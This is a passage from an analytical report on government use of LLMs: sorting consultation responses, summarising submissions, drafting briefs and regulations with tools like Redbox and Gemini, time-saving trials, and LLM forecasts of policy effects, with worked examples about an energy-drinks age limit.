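Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more to policy than the exact counts. In Scotland, the reviewers' corrections moved most themes by about one place or less in the ranking. But in the example question, the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

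Rankings are a reasonable guide to which concerns are common, but an objection can be decisive even if only one person raises it. Suppose only one of the 2,000 respondents, a trading standards officer, notices that the draft law defines an energy drink by the caffeine in each can, so manufacturers could avoid the age limit by selling smaller cans. If the tool sorts the other 1,999 responses perfectly and scores zero on this one, its average F1 is still 0.9995.

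The other checks are unlikely to catch the mistake either. The DWP evaluation excluded themes with under 5% of responses from its ranking comparison, which here would mean any theme raised by fewer than 100 people. An official who reads 200 responses at random has a 10% chance of seeing the officer's.

The objection can also be lost when the tool gets a perfect score. Suppose the tool files the officer's response under "enforcement" with 140 others, and a reviewer agrees, so the F1 for that response is 1. The minister learns that 141 people mentioned enforcement, but nobody learns about the smaller cans unless they open the response.

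A tool could help by flagging responses that fit no theme, but Consult rarely did this in Scotland. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times, though sometimes by mistake or to group negative comments. In the DWP evaluation, Consult had no such label, while the reviewers used theirs for about 3,200 responses. The Incubator for AI takes the low rate, 4.5%, as reassurance that the list missed no common theme. That's fair, but some of those responses could still have contained a serious objection.

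The Scottish reviewers later felt that an earlier, longer list had covered most of the missing themes. They advised other departments to trust the tool's original themes more and change them less. But the longer list would not help with the smaller cans if it also had a broad theme such as enforcement.

### Public comments on US rules

Missing an objection can be especially serious in rulemaking, the procedure US agencies use to propose, consult on and issue binding regulations. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to respond to significant comments. Ascher (2026) writes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies are developing AI tools to sort and categorise comments. Ascher doubts that officials can always check the results, because confirming that a summary left nothing out may mean reviewing all the comments again.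 Agencies could instead test a tool on past rules, or see whether it picks up comments that staff already consider significant.

The choice of model also affects what officials see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs 1,260 comments on a proposal about what shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models were 91% to 96% accurate at telling whether a comment supported the proposal, but they disagreed much more about a comment's main argument. When the models could name their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers had grouped similar labels. With a fixed list of 17 categories, all four agreed on 30% of comments, and each model's accuracy on themes was between 41% and 70%.

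A convenience-store worker objected that having to display set quantities would make fresh food go to waste. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are defensible, but the first might lead an official to consider exempting small shops, and the second to consider lowering the set quantities for perishable food.

Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. With the fixed list, the models either chose three or more themes between them or split over support and opposition on 266 comments (21%), so people would have much less to read. This method would miss an unusual comment if every model filed it under the same broad theme.

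*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach that makes the output easier to trace. Its system, which was applied to 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation, attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it finds. An official can quickly check whether the quotation supports the topic, but this check does not reveal topics that the system missed.

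### Summaries of individual submissions

Officials may also want written summaries of long submissions, but an early trial of this went badly. Amazon Web Services ran the trial in January and February 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, Meta's Llama2-70B summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It was told to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation.

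Five ASIC employees scored these summaries and human ones without knowing that AI had written some of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors complained of wrong information, missed points and "wordy and pointless" text, and thought checking the text could create more work. ASIC's chair told senators that the AI summary was bland but not misleading, but according to Amazon's draft report, some summaries contained misleading information.

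The trial was small, the team had only a week to adjust the model and its instructions, and three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from the scores. Consult's later results look much better, but they measure sorting, so they can't show how far written summaries have improved. LLM summaries of research often omit a finding's qualifications, and a consultation summary could similarly reduce "we support the limit if small shops get a year to prepare" to support for the limit.

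### Responses written by AI

The public can use LLMs too. *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes a US Transportation Department adviser who said that requests which used to get about 10 responses now get 500 "because everybody puts it in a chatbot". These were requests for market research and bids, which companies have a commercial reason to answer, so the figures don't show that policy consultations face a similar increase.

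Counts of themes will become less reliable if people use LLMs to mass-produce responses. Suppose 200 of 2,000 responses to a consultation on energy drinks, or 10%, defend parental choice. Someone then uses an LLM to submit another 500 versions of the same argument under different names, which raises the share to 700 of 2,500, or 28%. Officials can spot a traditional letter-writing campaign by its repeated text, but an LLM can word every version differently.

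Discarding every response that looks AI-written would be a mistake, because a shopkeeper who struggles with written English might use a chatbot to express a genuine concern. Officials can judge an argument on its merits without knowing who or what wrote it. Working out how many people hold the view is much harder, but consultations have never measured this well because respondents choose whether to take part.

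Agencies may respond by using more AI themselves. Wilkinson reports that a Defense Department request for proposals allowed AI to summarise bids and highlight their strengths and weaknesses, but left final judgements to government staff. One model could then write a bid and another summarise it before any official reads it.

### Processing every response without reading it

Manual analysis isn't perfect either. In DSIT's early test, the human advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in almost 2.5% of cases. Analysts also often draw up their themes from a sample, while Consult uses all the responses. Many departments pay consultants to do the work, at up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. So even without AI, the officials who advise the minister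 may never have read most of the responses.

Officials learn from reading consultation responses themselves. The Institute for Government argues that policy makers have usually built their first expertise by gathering and synthesising evidence, which is work that LLMs do quickly. An official who has read hundreds of shopkeepers' accounts of angry teenagers knows more about enforcing an age limit than one who has only seen a bar chart, and is better able to notice when the chart looks wrong.

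In most evaluations of Consult so far, people have checked its work. The Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response but were uneasy about trusting the output with no human checks. The government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response, and the Incubator for AI plans a wider roll-out in 2027. DSIT's record lists as an open legal question how to ensure that all responses are "appropriately read and considered".

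A department could have the tool count the themes and officials read the responses most likely to contain technical objections. In Scotland, organisations sent only 132 of the 2,207 responses, or 6%, so officials could read them all in full, along with any other responses that fit no theme. They would probably notice the point about smaller cans if a trade body raised it, but not if a shop assistant raised it and the tool had filed the response under enforcement.

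## Drafting briefs, regulations and bills

An official at the health ministry now has to turn a research review and a list of consultation themes into a brief of a few pages. British officials have done this kind of work with Redbox, an AI assistant named after the red cases that carry ministers' papers. The Incubator for AI built the original, which helped more than 5,000 officials summarise documents and draft briefings, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). DBT developed its own version from the code, which was free to reuse.

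### From uploaded papers to a draft

The official record of the Department for Business and Trade's version of Redbox shows that it used retrieval-augmented generation. The software split each uploaded document into short passages and stored each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning. When an official typed a request, Redbox first classified it as a summary, a search or a conversation. It then sent the passages closest in meaning to the request to Claude 3 Sonnet, an LLM from 2024, which wrote the answer and cited its sources. Redbox could also draw on GOV.UK and Wikipedia.

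To measure closeness, Redbox used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top half multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. A result of 1 means the lists point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

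Suppose an official asks how an age limit on energy drinks would affect small shops, and the request becomes the list of numbers (3, 4). Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

- A passage on lost sales becomes (4, 3), so its similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.
- A passage on customers who abuse staff for refusing a sale becomes (5, 0), so its similarity is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.60.

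DBT's developers set the cut-off at 0.65, which they considered high, so that Redbox would retrieve only relevant material. Redbox would therefore use the passage on sales and leave out the one on abuse. The same trade-off between precision and recall arises in screening studies. The official would get an accurate paragraph with correct citations, and would notice the omission only if they already knew about the abuse.

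The central version worked more simply, passing the official's text to a model of their choice with as few added instructions as possible, according to *DSIT*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of that version. It first converted documents to plain text, which could strip out the tables and footnotes where researchers often put the limits of a finding.

### The permitted uses and the reported ones

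According to the Department for Business and Trade's record, Redbox was not designed for tasks that require "advanced reasoning, planning, or decision-making capabilities beyond information retrieval and generation", or for critical work in which an error could have severe consequences. But the record also lists trade negotiation strategy and product safety standards among the documents that staff might upload. A summary of a safety standard may be harmless as background reading but could do real damage if an official relied on it in advice about a dangerous product.

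The record divides decision making into four stages: identifying the problem, gathering and analysing information, evaluating options, and choosing one. It places Redbox in the second stage and leaves the other three to people. But the department also accepts in the record that the outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process" through which information they include and how they present it. The department therefore describes Redbox as support while conceding that it might make a difference under the causal test.

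The central record goes further, stating that Redbox has no integration into decision making, because users choose what to ask and what to do with the answer. Yet it also describes Redbox as finding information in large sets of documents and "thereby aiding in decision-making and policy development". Both statements can be true if "integration" means a formal step in a procedure, but then we learn little from the denial about Redbox's influence on decisions.

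Staff accounts suggest that some officials used Redbox for more than retrieval. *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) describes a three-month trial with 15 people. A policy adviser on company law used Redbox to find themes in a body of material. It did not identify one theme the adviser expected, changes in the labour market, but it found others that the adviser considered valid. The adviser concluded that Redbox had revealed themes they "might have overlooked" due to their "professional biases", and compared using it to talking with subject specialists.

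The adviser may be right, but Redbox could also have missed a theme. An expert's expectation is partly bias and partly knowledge, and someone would have to reread the documents to tell which it was here. Laing doesn't mention anyone doing so. Deciding which themes a body of evidence contains also frames the issue, so it is more consequential than looking up a fact. Another user in the trial said Redbox works best for people who already know the subject. If so, it helps least when an official is new to a policy area and most needs a summary.

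The two versions also kept records differently. DBT stored a copy of every interaction, so its staff could later check what an official had asked and what the model had written. The central version kept data for 30 days. Many policies take longer than that to reach a minister, so the exchange behind a brief could be deleted before anyone questioned the brief.

### The Submissions Checker

The Incubator for AI retired its code for Redbox in December 2025. DBT kept its own version and renamed it DBT Assist (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). Users now choose from tools built for particular jobs instead of starting with an empty chat box. One tool extracts information about companies from internal databases, and another, the Submissions Checker, reviews drafts intended for ministers. DBT Assist continues at the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade,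 which replaced DBT in July 2026 (Apolitical, *DBT Assist*).

A policy adviser praised the Submissions Checker because it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases" and provides an independent check. Judging whether evidence supports an argument sounds like advanced reasoning, which the Redbox record ruled out. The record also ruled out planning, yet DBT was working on a "Negotiation Planner" for trade precedents. The department may have good grounds for going beyond the record, since the planner may only look up what past agreements contain, and newer models can do much that Claude 3 Sonnet could not. But Dennen and Chernbumroong give no figures on how often the checker finds a real flaw or misses one.

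An official who uses AI to check a draft rather than write it has to work out an argument before the tool comments, so they are more likely to have reasons of their own. An official who starts from a model's draft may find it hard to think of a different one. But a checker works from the text it receives. It might point out that the case for an age limit of 16 is weak, but it may be less likely to suggest a limit on caffeine content if the official never considered one.

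The same adviser said that the checker saves time because senior officials return fewer drafts for correction. That is a benefit if they used to return drafts over unclear sentences, but if they returned them because the argument was wrong, a smoother draft with the same argument might now get through.

Dennen and Chernbumroong describe officials as personally responsible for the AI-generated summaries they use in ministerial submissions: "their name is on it". Page-level citations make it easier for officials to check that the cited page supports a sentence in the summary, but they could still miss a contradiction elsewhere in the source.

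### Time savings in the British trials

The largest British trial gave more than 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, for three months. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the UK government's June 2025 press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*. The release equates this to nearly two working weeks a year, but over 220 working days it comes to about 95 hours, or 13 working days, which is more than two and a half working weeks.

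The bigger problem is that participants estimated the 26 minutes themselves. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without the tool, and they may forget to count time spent rewording a request or correcting the answer. The average also combines drafting with summarising emails and updating records, so it doesn't measure how much time a policy official saves on a brief.

An average can also depend heavily on a few enthusiastic users. In Japan's survey of staff with access to the Gennai platform, the average saving was 110 minutes a week, close to the British trial's 130. UA.News' *AI saved Japanese civil servants 110 minutes weekly* reports that 5.2% of respondents said they saved five to ten hours, and 3.2% said they saved ten hours or more. If the average covers everyone who answered, this 8.4% would account for at least 35 of the 110 minutes (0.052 × 300 + 0.032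 × 600). Meanwhile, 31.2% rarely or never used the platform.

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) examined its own part of the British trial more closely. It gave 1,000 staff Copilot licences between October and December 2024 and published the results in August 2025 as *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (DBT, 2025). *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes a diary study, interviews and observed tasks. Evaluators planned to watch staff do these tasks with and without Copilot, according to *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (DBT, 2025). Observation is a useful check on the diaries because it doesn't rely on people guessing how much time they saved.

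Most Copilot users saved a little time, and they saved the most on written tasks, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). Generating images and scheduling took longer with Copilot than without it. The evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity".

This doesn't contradict the time savings. An official who writes a submission in three hours instead of four saves an hour, but productivity rises only if the department gets more or better work from the same hours. The official might use the hour to write another submission, check the first one, or answer email. A policy team's output is also hard to measure, since a team that talks a minister out of a bad idea may have little to show for it. The evaluation could therefore have missed a gain, especially in three months. Still, the government used savings of this kind to support its case for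 efficiencies worth billions of pounds, and the department that looked for the resulting productivity gain didn't find one.

DBT also ran a larger trial of Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025, with about 200 users by February. It planned surveys before and after, a week-long diary, interviews and a cost-benefit analysis. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial*, on 28 September 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, Redbox saved time on research tasks, but tasks such as data analysis took longer. This fits the record's warning that Redbox was a tool for finding and rewording information.

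The evaluation appeared eighteen months after the trial ended. By then, the Incubator for AI had retired the original Redbox, DBT had rebuilt and renamed its own version, and several generations of models had followed Claude 3 Sonnet. The evaluation is useful evidence about the trial, but the published version came too late to inform the decision to turn Redbox into DBT Assist. Departments could shorten the delay by publishing basic results, such as which tasks take longer, as they go.

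### The quality of machine-written briefs

These figures don't measure the quality of the briefs. Safaei and Longo tested it directly in an early experiment, reported in *The End of the Policy Analyst*. Two panels of retired senior public servants used a set of criteria to judge briefing notes written by a machine, by people, or by a machine and then edited by people. One panel knew that a machine had written some of the notes, but the other didn't, a precaution missing from the Behavioural Insights Team's comparison.

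The system could not write a useful briefing note on its own. The panels' feedback suggested that its notes could still supplement an analyst's work, and Safaei and Longo expected the notes to improve, particularly if a system could learn from earlier briefings. Current models write much better than the experiment's language tools and can process far more material at once, so we can't use the result to predict how a panel would rate a brief written today.

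A more recent blind test covered patent drafting rather than policy drafting. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* describes an experiment from October 2026 by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. They followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Independent lawyers scored the drafts without knowing who had used the AI assistant. Access to it raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 90-day gain would move an average draft from better than 50% of unassisted drafts to better than about 65%.

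The researchers then asked the lawyers to review a patent application without AI. Those with at least seven years' experience did better on average if they had been given the assistant earlier, but junior lawyers did not. The result for junior lawyers is more worrying for government departments, because junior officials write many first drafts and are expected to review the draft well when a model writes it instead. If working with the assistant doesn't make them better at reviewing, they will need to learn it some other way.

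There are reasons to be careful with the comparison. Google funded the study and had patent work with the firms that took part, only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage, and the paper is not yet peer-reviewed. A patent application also has a fairly fixed form and one main aim, while a brief has to weigh competing aims. A better-written brief could still rank those aims in a way the minister would reject.

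### Drafting a regulation

A brief can describe two options and leave the choice open, but a regulation has to settle the details. If the minister chooses an age limit, somebody must still decide how much caffeine makes something an energy drink, whether to measure it per can or per litre, whether iced coffee counts, how shops should check ages, how large the fine is, and when the rule starts. Measuring caffeine per can creates the loophole for smaller cans. An official who has thought only about the age limit may ask an LLM for "a regulation banning energy drinks for under-16s" and get a draft that settles all the other details too.

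The US Department of Transportation plans to draft federal rules in this way with Google's Gemini, according to a January 2026 report by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest.

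The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords, and got a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a planned rule. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the legally binding part, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Another recalled the presenter using the phrase "word salad" for most of what goes into the preambles, where agencies explain and justify their rules.

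At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, in 30 days. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said, according to notes of the meeting. "We want good enough." He added that the department was "flooding the zone".

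Staff objected that writing a rule takes knowledge of the subject, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes in transport rules can kill people. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Another thought the staff's job would be "to proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. Neither a department spokesperson nor Zerzan responded to ProPublica's request for comment.

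A draft takes only minutes to produce, but the time left to check it within the 30-day target depends on how many drafts arrive at once. A team with 20 working days can spend all of them on one rule, or two days each on ten. ProPublica also reports that the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people are available to check more rules.

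It is unclear how far the plan has gone. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a then unpublished aviation rule. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them were sceptical of Zerzan's claim, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

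### Whether the plan goes beyond support

A week after ProPublica's report, Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argued in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that the plan "goes well beyond using LLMs to support agency decisionmaking" and that the models are "set to do the deciding". He pointed to the 80% to 90% figure, the reduction of staff to proofreaders, and the contempt for written justifications. He also quoted a prediction that people will do little more than monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

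Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An official at the department's transit agency made the prediction about AI-to-AI interactions on a panel about adopting AI in general, and was describing what might happen eventually. The remark about proofreading was an employee's impression of the presentation. The notes of Zerzan's meeting are stronger evidence. They show that he wanted many rules quickly and would accept lower quality, but not that he wanted Gemini to choose the policies.

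The share of the drafting that a model does is also a poor measure of who decides. If officials settle the caffeine threshold, the exemptions and the fine, they have decided nearly everything that matters, even if a model then writes 90% of the words. But officials who supply only a topic and let the model fill in all three have decided very little, even if they later rewrite half of the sentences.

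The December demonstration looked more like the second case, because the presenter typed in only keywords. But demonstrations are designed to impress, and the rule writers might give Gemini much fuller instructions in practice. Under the formal test, the plan changes nothing, since officials with legal authority would still issue the rules. Under the causal test, the answer depends on how much of the content officials specify in advance and how much they change afterwards. ProPublica's report doesn't contain enough information to determine either.

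Ascher's argument is most convincing under the reasons test. If a model writes the preamble and officials regard it as word salad, the published reasons for the rule may not be anyone's reasons. Officials might have good reasons that they never wrote down, or none at all. It is fair to say that the plan, as presented to staff, goes beyond decision support, because a complete draft fixes details and supplies reasons before any official has considered them, though it is an overstatement to say that Gemini would make the decisions.

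Ascher also argues that an agency may break the law if it rubber-stamps a model's output, though he admits no court has tested this. He advises campaigners to look for errors in the department's new rules and press it to disclose when it has used AI. Disclosure would also help answer the factual question, particularly if the department had to publish its instructions to the model alongside the first draft. Anyone could then compare the two and see which details the officials had chosen.

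### AI-written bills

Legislatures have a related problem when bills already written with AI reach their professional drafters. Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, relayed a Politico report in August that error-ridden AI-written bills were swamping the US House of Representatives' Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into legal text.

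Lawyers who draft legislation may find a flawed bill harder to work with than a one-page note in plain English. If a member requests an age limit on energy drinks in a note that doesn't mention fines, the lawyer knows to ask about them. If an AI-written bill contains a fine of $5,000, the lawyer can't tell whether the figure came from the member or the model, and the member's staff may not know either.

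The bills also show a gap in the time-saving figures. A congressional aide who produces a bill in ten minutes would report a large saving in a survey, even if a lawyer in another office had to work the extra hours. The British trials relied on users' reports of their own time, so they could have missed similar extra work for those who received the drafts.

The British officials Hilary Benn described mostly use AI to check draft legislation, much as DBT uses its Submissions Checker. The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to use AI to help write laws, link them to court rulings and public services, track their effects, and suggest amendments. At the launch, the government forecast that this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

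The suggested amendments matter more than the speed. In the American cases, a person picks the topic before a model writes anything. A system that monitors every law and proposes changes also helps determine which problems the government notices, the stage of decision-making that Simon called intelligence. Ministers could reject every proposal, but they would be choosing from a list the system drew up.

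## Modelling the outcomes of a policy

Officials writing the energy-drinks brief also have to estimate what each option would do. For a tax, the finance ministry will want to know how much it would raise and which households would pay. For an age limit, the minister will want to know whether teenagers would drink fewer energy drinks and whether parliament would pass it. Officials use different models for these questions.

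| Model | What goes in | What it computes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsimulation | A household survey and the tax and benefit rules | Each household's taxes and benefits before and after a change | The survey represents the country and, in the simplest version, nobody changes their behaviour |
| Statistical forecast | Past data on policies and outcomes | The past relationship, applied to the new policy | The relationship will still hold |
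| LLM prediction | A description of the people or the policy, and a question | A likely answer or effect | The training text reflects how these people would respond |

### Microsimulation

A microsimulation model works through a survey one household at a time. Suppose one household stands for 1,500 similar ones. The model calculates that household's tax under the current rules, then under the proposed rules. If the household would pay £200 more a year, that adds £300,000 to the estimated revenue (200 × 1,500). The model does the same for every other household and adds up the results.

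The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, has a model of this kind called TAXBEN. It can break down results by income, region or family type, according to IFS (2021), and covers taxes that raised about three-quarters of British tax revenue in 2017–18. Analysts regularly do this kind of modelling for Budgets, according to UKMOD, the project behind another British model.

Microsimulation doesn't need AI, because governments have already written down the tax rules, but AI can help with the survey data, which usually include too few rich households and understate some kinds of income. HM Treasury's *Policy Engine UK*, an official record from December 2024, describes an open-source model that tries to correct these problems with machine learning. The model pools several years of survey data and makes a copy of the households. It gives the copies incomes predicted from tax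 records, then adjusts how many real households each one stands for until the totals match official statistics. It also fills in wealth and spending from other surveys.

The predicted incomes matter most for a tax on high earners, the group the survey covers worst. The Treasury didn't evaluate these predictions directly, but it compared the model's results with those of its existing model. For national insurance, almost 60% of the results were within 0.5% of the existing model's. The Treasury called this very accurate, though over 40% were further apart. The income tax results were less promising, possibly because the two models define their variables differently.

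The Treasury wrote that it "does not currently use PolicyEngine" but was exploring the idea. The model's funder, the Nuffield Foundation, says in *Advancing evidence-based policy with AI & tax-benefit microsimulation* that PolicyEngine's tools "are now used within government". Both statements could be true, since another department might use the tools or the Treasury might have started using them later.

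### The revenue from a tax rise

People often respond to a higher tax rate by working less, moving income elsewhere or declaring less of it. Suppose a government raises a tax from 40% to 45% on a base of 100. The tax currently brings in 40. If the base stayed the same, it would bring in 45. But taxpayers now keep 55p of each extra pound instead of 60p, so the base may shrink. A simple way to model this is:

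new base = 100 × (0.55 ÷ 0.60)^e

change in revenue = 0.45 × new base − 40

The exponent *e*, called an elasticity, measures how strongly the base responds to the share that taxpayers keep.

| *e* | New base | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 45.0 | +5.0 |
| 0.25 | 97.8 | 44.0 | +4.0 |
| 1 | 91.7 | 41.3 | +1.3 |
| 1.5 | 87.8 | 39.5 | −0.5 |

Above an *e* of about 1.35, the tax rise loses money. An official who writes in a brief that the rise "would raise 4.0" has therefore already chosen an *e* of 0.25. That choice may be sensible, but a minister who sees only one figure, and is inclined to trust it, has no reason to ask about *e*. A brief with all four rows would show that the case for the tax rise depends on *e*, and the minister could then ask officials how they know its value.

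Whoever chooses the value of *e* might determine whether the tax rise goes ahead, even if the model applies every tax rule correctly. An LLM summary could also report the 4.0 figure without the assumption behind it.

### Forecasts from past data

Analysts usually estimate *e* with a statistical model. They look at how incomes changed after earlier tax changes and assume that people will respond similarly next time. Likewise, if past price rises of 10% cut sales of energy drinks by 8%, they might predict that a tax raising the price by 20% would cut sales by 16%.

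One advantage of this method is that analysts can test it. They can fit the model to data up to 2023, use it to predict 2024 and compare the prediction with what happened. But this only shows whether the model works for changes like those in the data. If no shop in the data ever had to refuse a teenager, the model cannot learn the effect of an age limit. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that statistical models in general extrapolate poorly when a policy is new or circumstances change.

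A larger dataset helps if it contains more kinds of policy. The OECD's *Policy evaluation* describes how the organisation used AI to assess more than 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries and identify combinations that had reduced emissions. This evidence is about the past, so a government that copies a combination is still assuming that what worked in other countries will work at home.

### Simulated respondents

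LLMs seem to offer a way to model a policy's outcomes when past data is lacking. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old shopkeeper in Leeds who votes Labour, and tells it to answer a survey question as that person would. The researcher repeats this with thousands of descriptions that together match the population. To estimate a policy's effect, they run the survey with and without the policy and calculate the difference between the results.

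According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced the "silicon sample" by showing that an LLM given people's demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers could match broad averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt, according to *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026).

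Predicting the results of experiments is a more relevant test of a model than predicting survey averages, because a minister needs to know what a policy would change. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

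The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with a slightly different set of 469 effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling published results. But the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which correlation doesn't measure. If three policies cut consumption by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts cuts of 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. Officials could use those predictions to rank the policies but not to work out whether any of them is worth the cost.

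### Realistic answers and accurate effects

Since the true effect of a new policy is unknown, researchers often check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check works. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of 11 messages about climate change or were in a control group. Three LLMs then simulated each person's answers.

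The LLMs' individual answers were about as accurate as those of ordinary regression models trained on human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 percentage points for the LLMs and 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the LLMs' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

A policy's effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without it, so small errors in each can produce a large error in the effect. Suppose 40% of teenagers would buy an energy drink without the policy and 30% with it. A simulation that gives 45% and 25% is five points out on each figure, but it predicts an effect of 20 points instead of 10.

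Li and Ji also tried choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, as a department might, but this made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was 0.11 in the human data and 0.39 in the GPT simulations. A simulated teenager who agrees that energy drinks are unhealthy may therefore be too likely to stop buying them.

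All three LLMs were small and are now well behind the best available, so the size of these errors is probably out of date. The problem with the check is more likely to last, because realistic answers don't guarantee an accurate difference, whichever model produces them.

### Forecasts by newer models

The most encouraging recent evidence, from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), comes from asking a model to forecast the effect directly, without simulating people. Vivalt gave LLMs economists' registered study plans and compared the forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

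GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, answered 862 of these questions, from 21 papers, with an average error of 0.098 standard deviations. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast would have given an average error of 0.122. If teenagers' sleep has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, an error of 0.098 is about six minutes. So a minister could probably conclude from the forecast that an age limit won't add an hour of sleep, but would struggle to distinguish a gain of five minutes from no gain.

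The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, they did so 75% to 83% of the time. Officials should ask for these ranges, because they can change which options look best. When Vivalt picked the top tenth of forecasts by the optimistic end of the range instead of the average, 21% to 40% of the picks changed.

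The main reason for caution is the choice of studies. Vivalt used detailed plans, mostly for randomised trials, and dropped about half of the possible questions because the plan and the published result didn't match closely enough. The models tended to do better with longer descriptions, but a minister's new idea may be only a paragraph long. Two of the papers covered policies quite similar to the energy-drinks proposal (school phone bans, and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food stamps), but two papers are too few to show how well the models forecast the effects of new government rules.

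Newer models are one likely reason these forecasts did so much better than Li and Ji's simulations. The different topics may be another, and the method may matter too. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared two ways of predicting American opinion polls with GPT-4o mini. Asking the model for the spread of answers across a group worked better than simulating the individuals one by one.

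More training on human data also seems to help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on responses from 210 experiments. In studies it hadn't seen, its predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than before training. A department with years of its own survey data could try the same, though the model would still be extrapolating from past questions.

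### Minority groups

LLMs are least reliable at predicting how a policy would affect particular groups, which ministers often want to know. Chen and colleagues tested four models on an American survey and another covering 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographic details. At best, the models matched the table on the American questions, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on the international ones.

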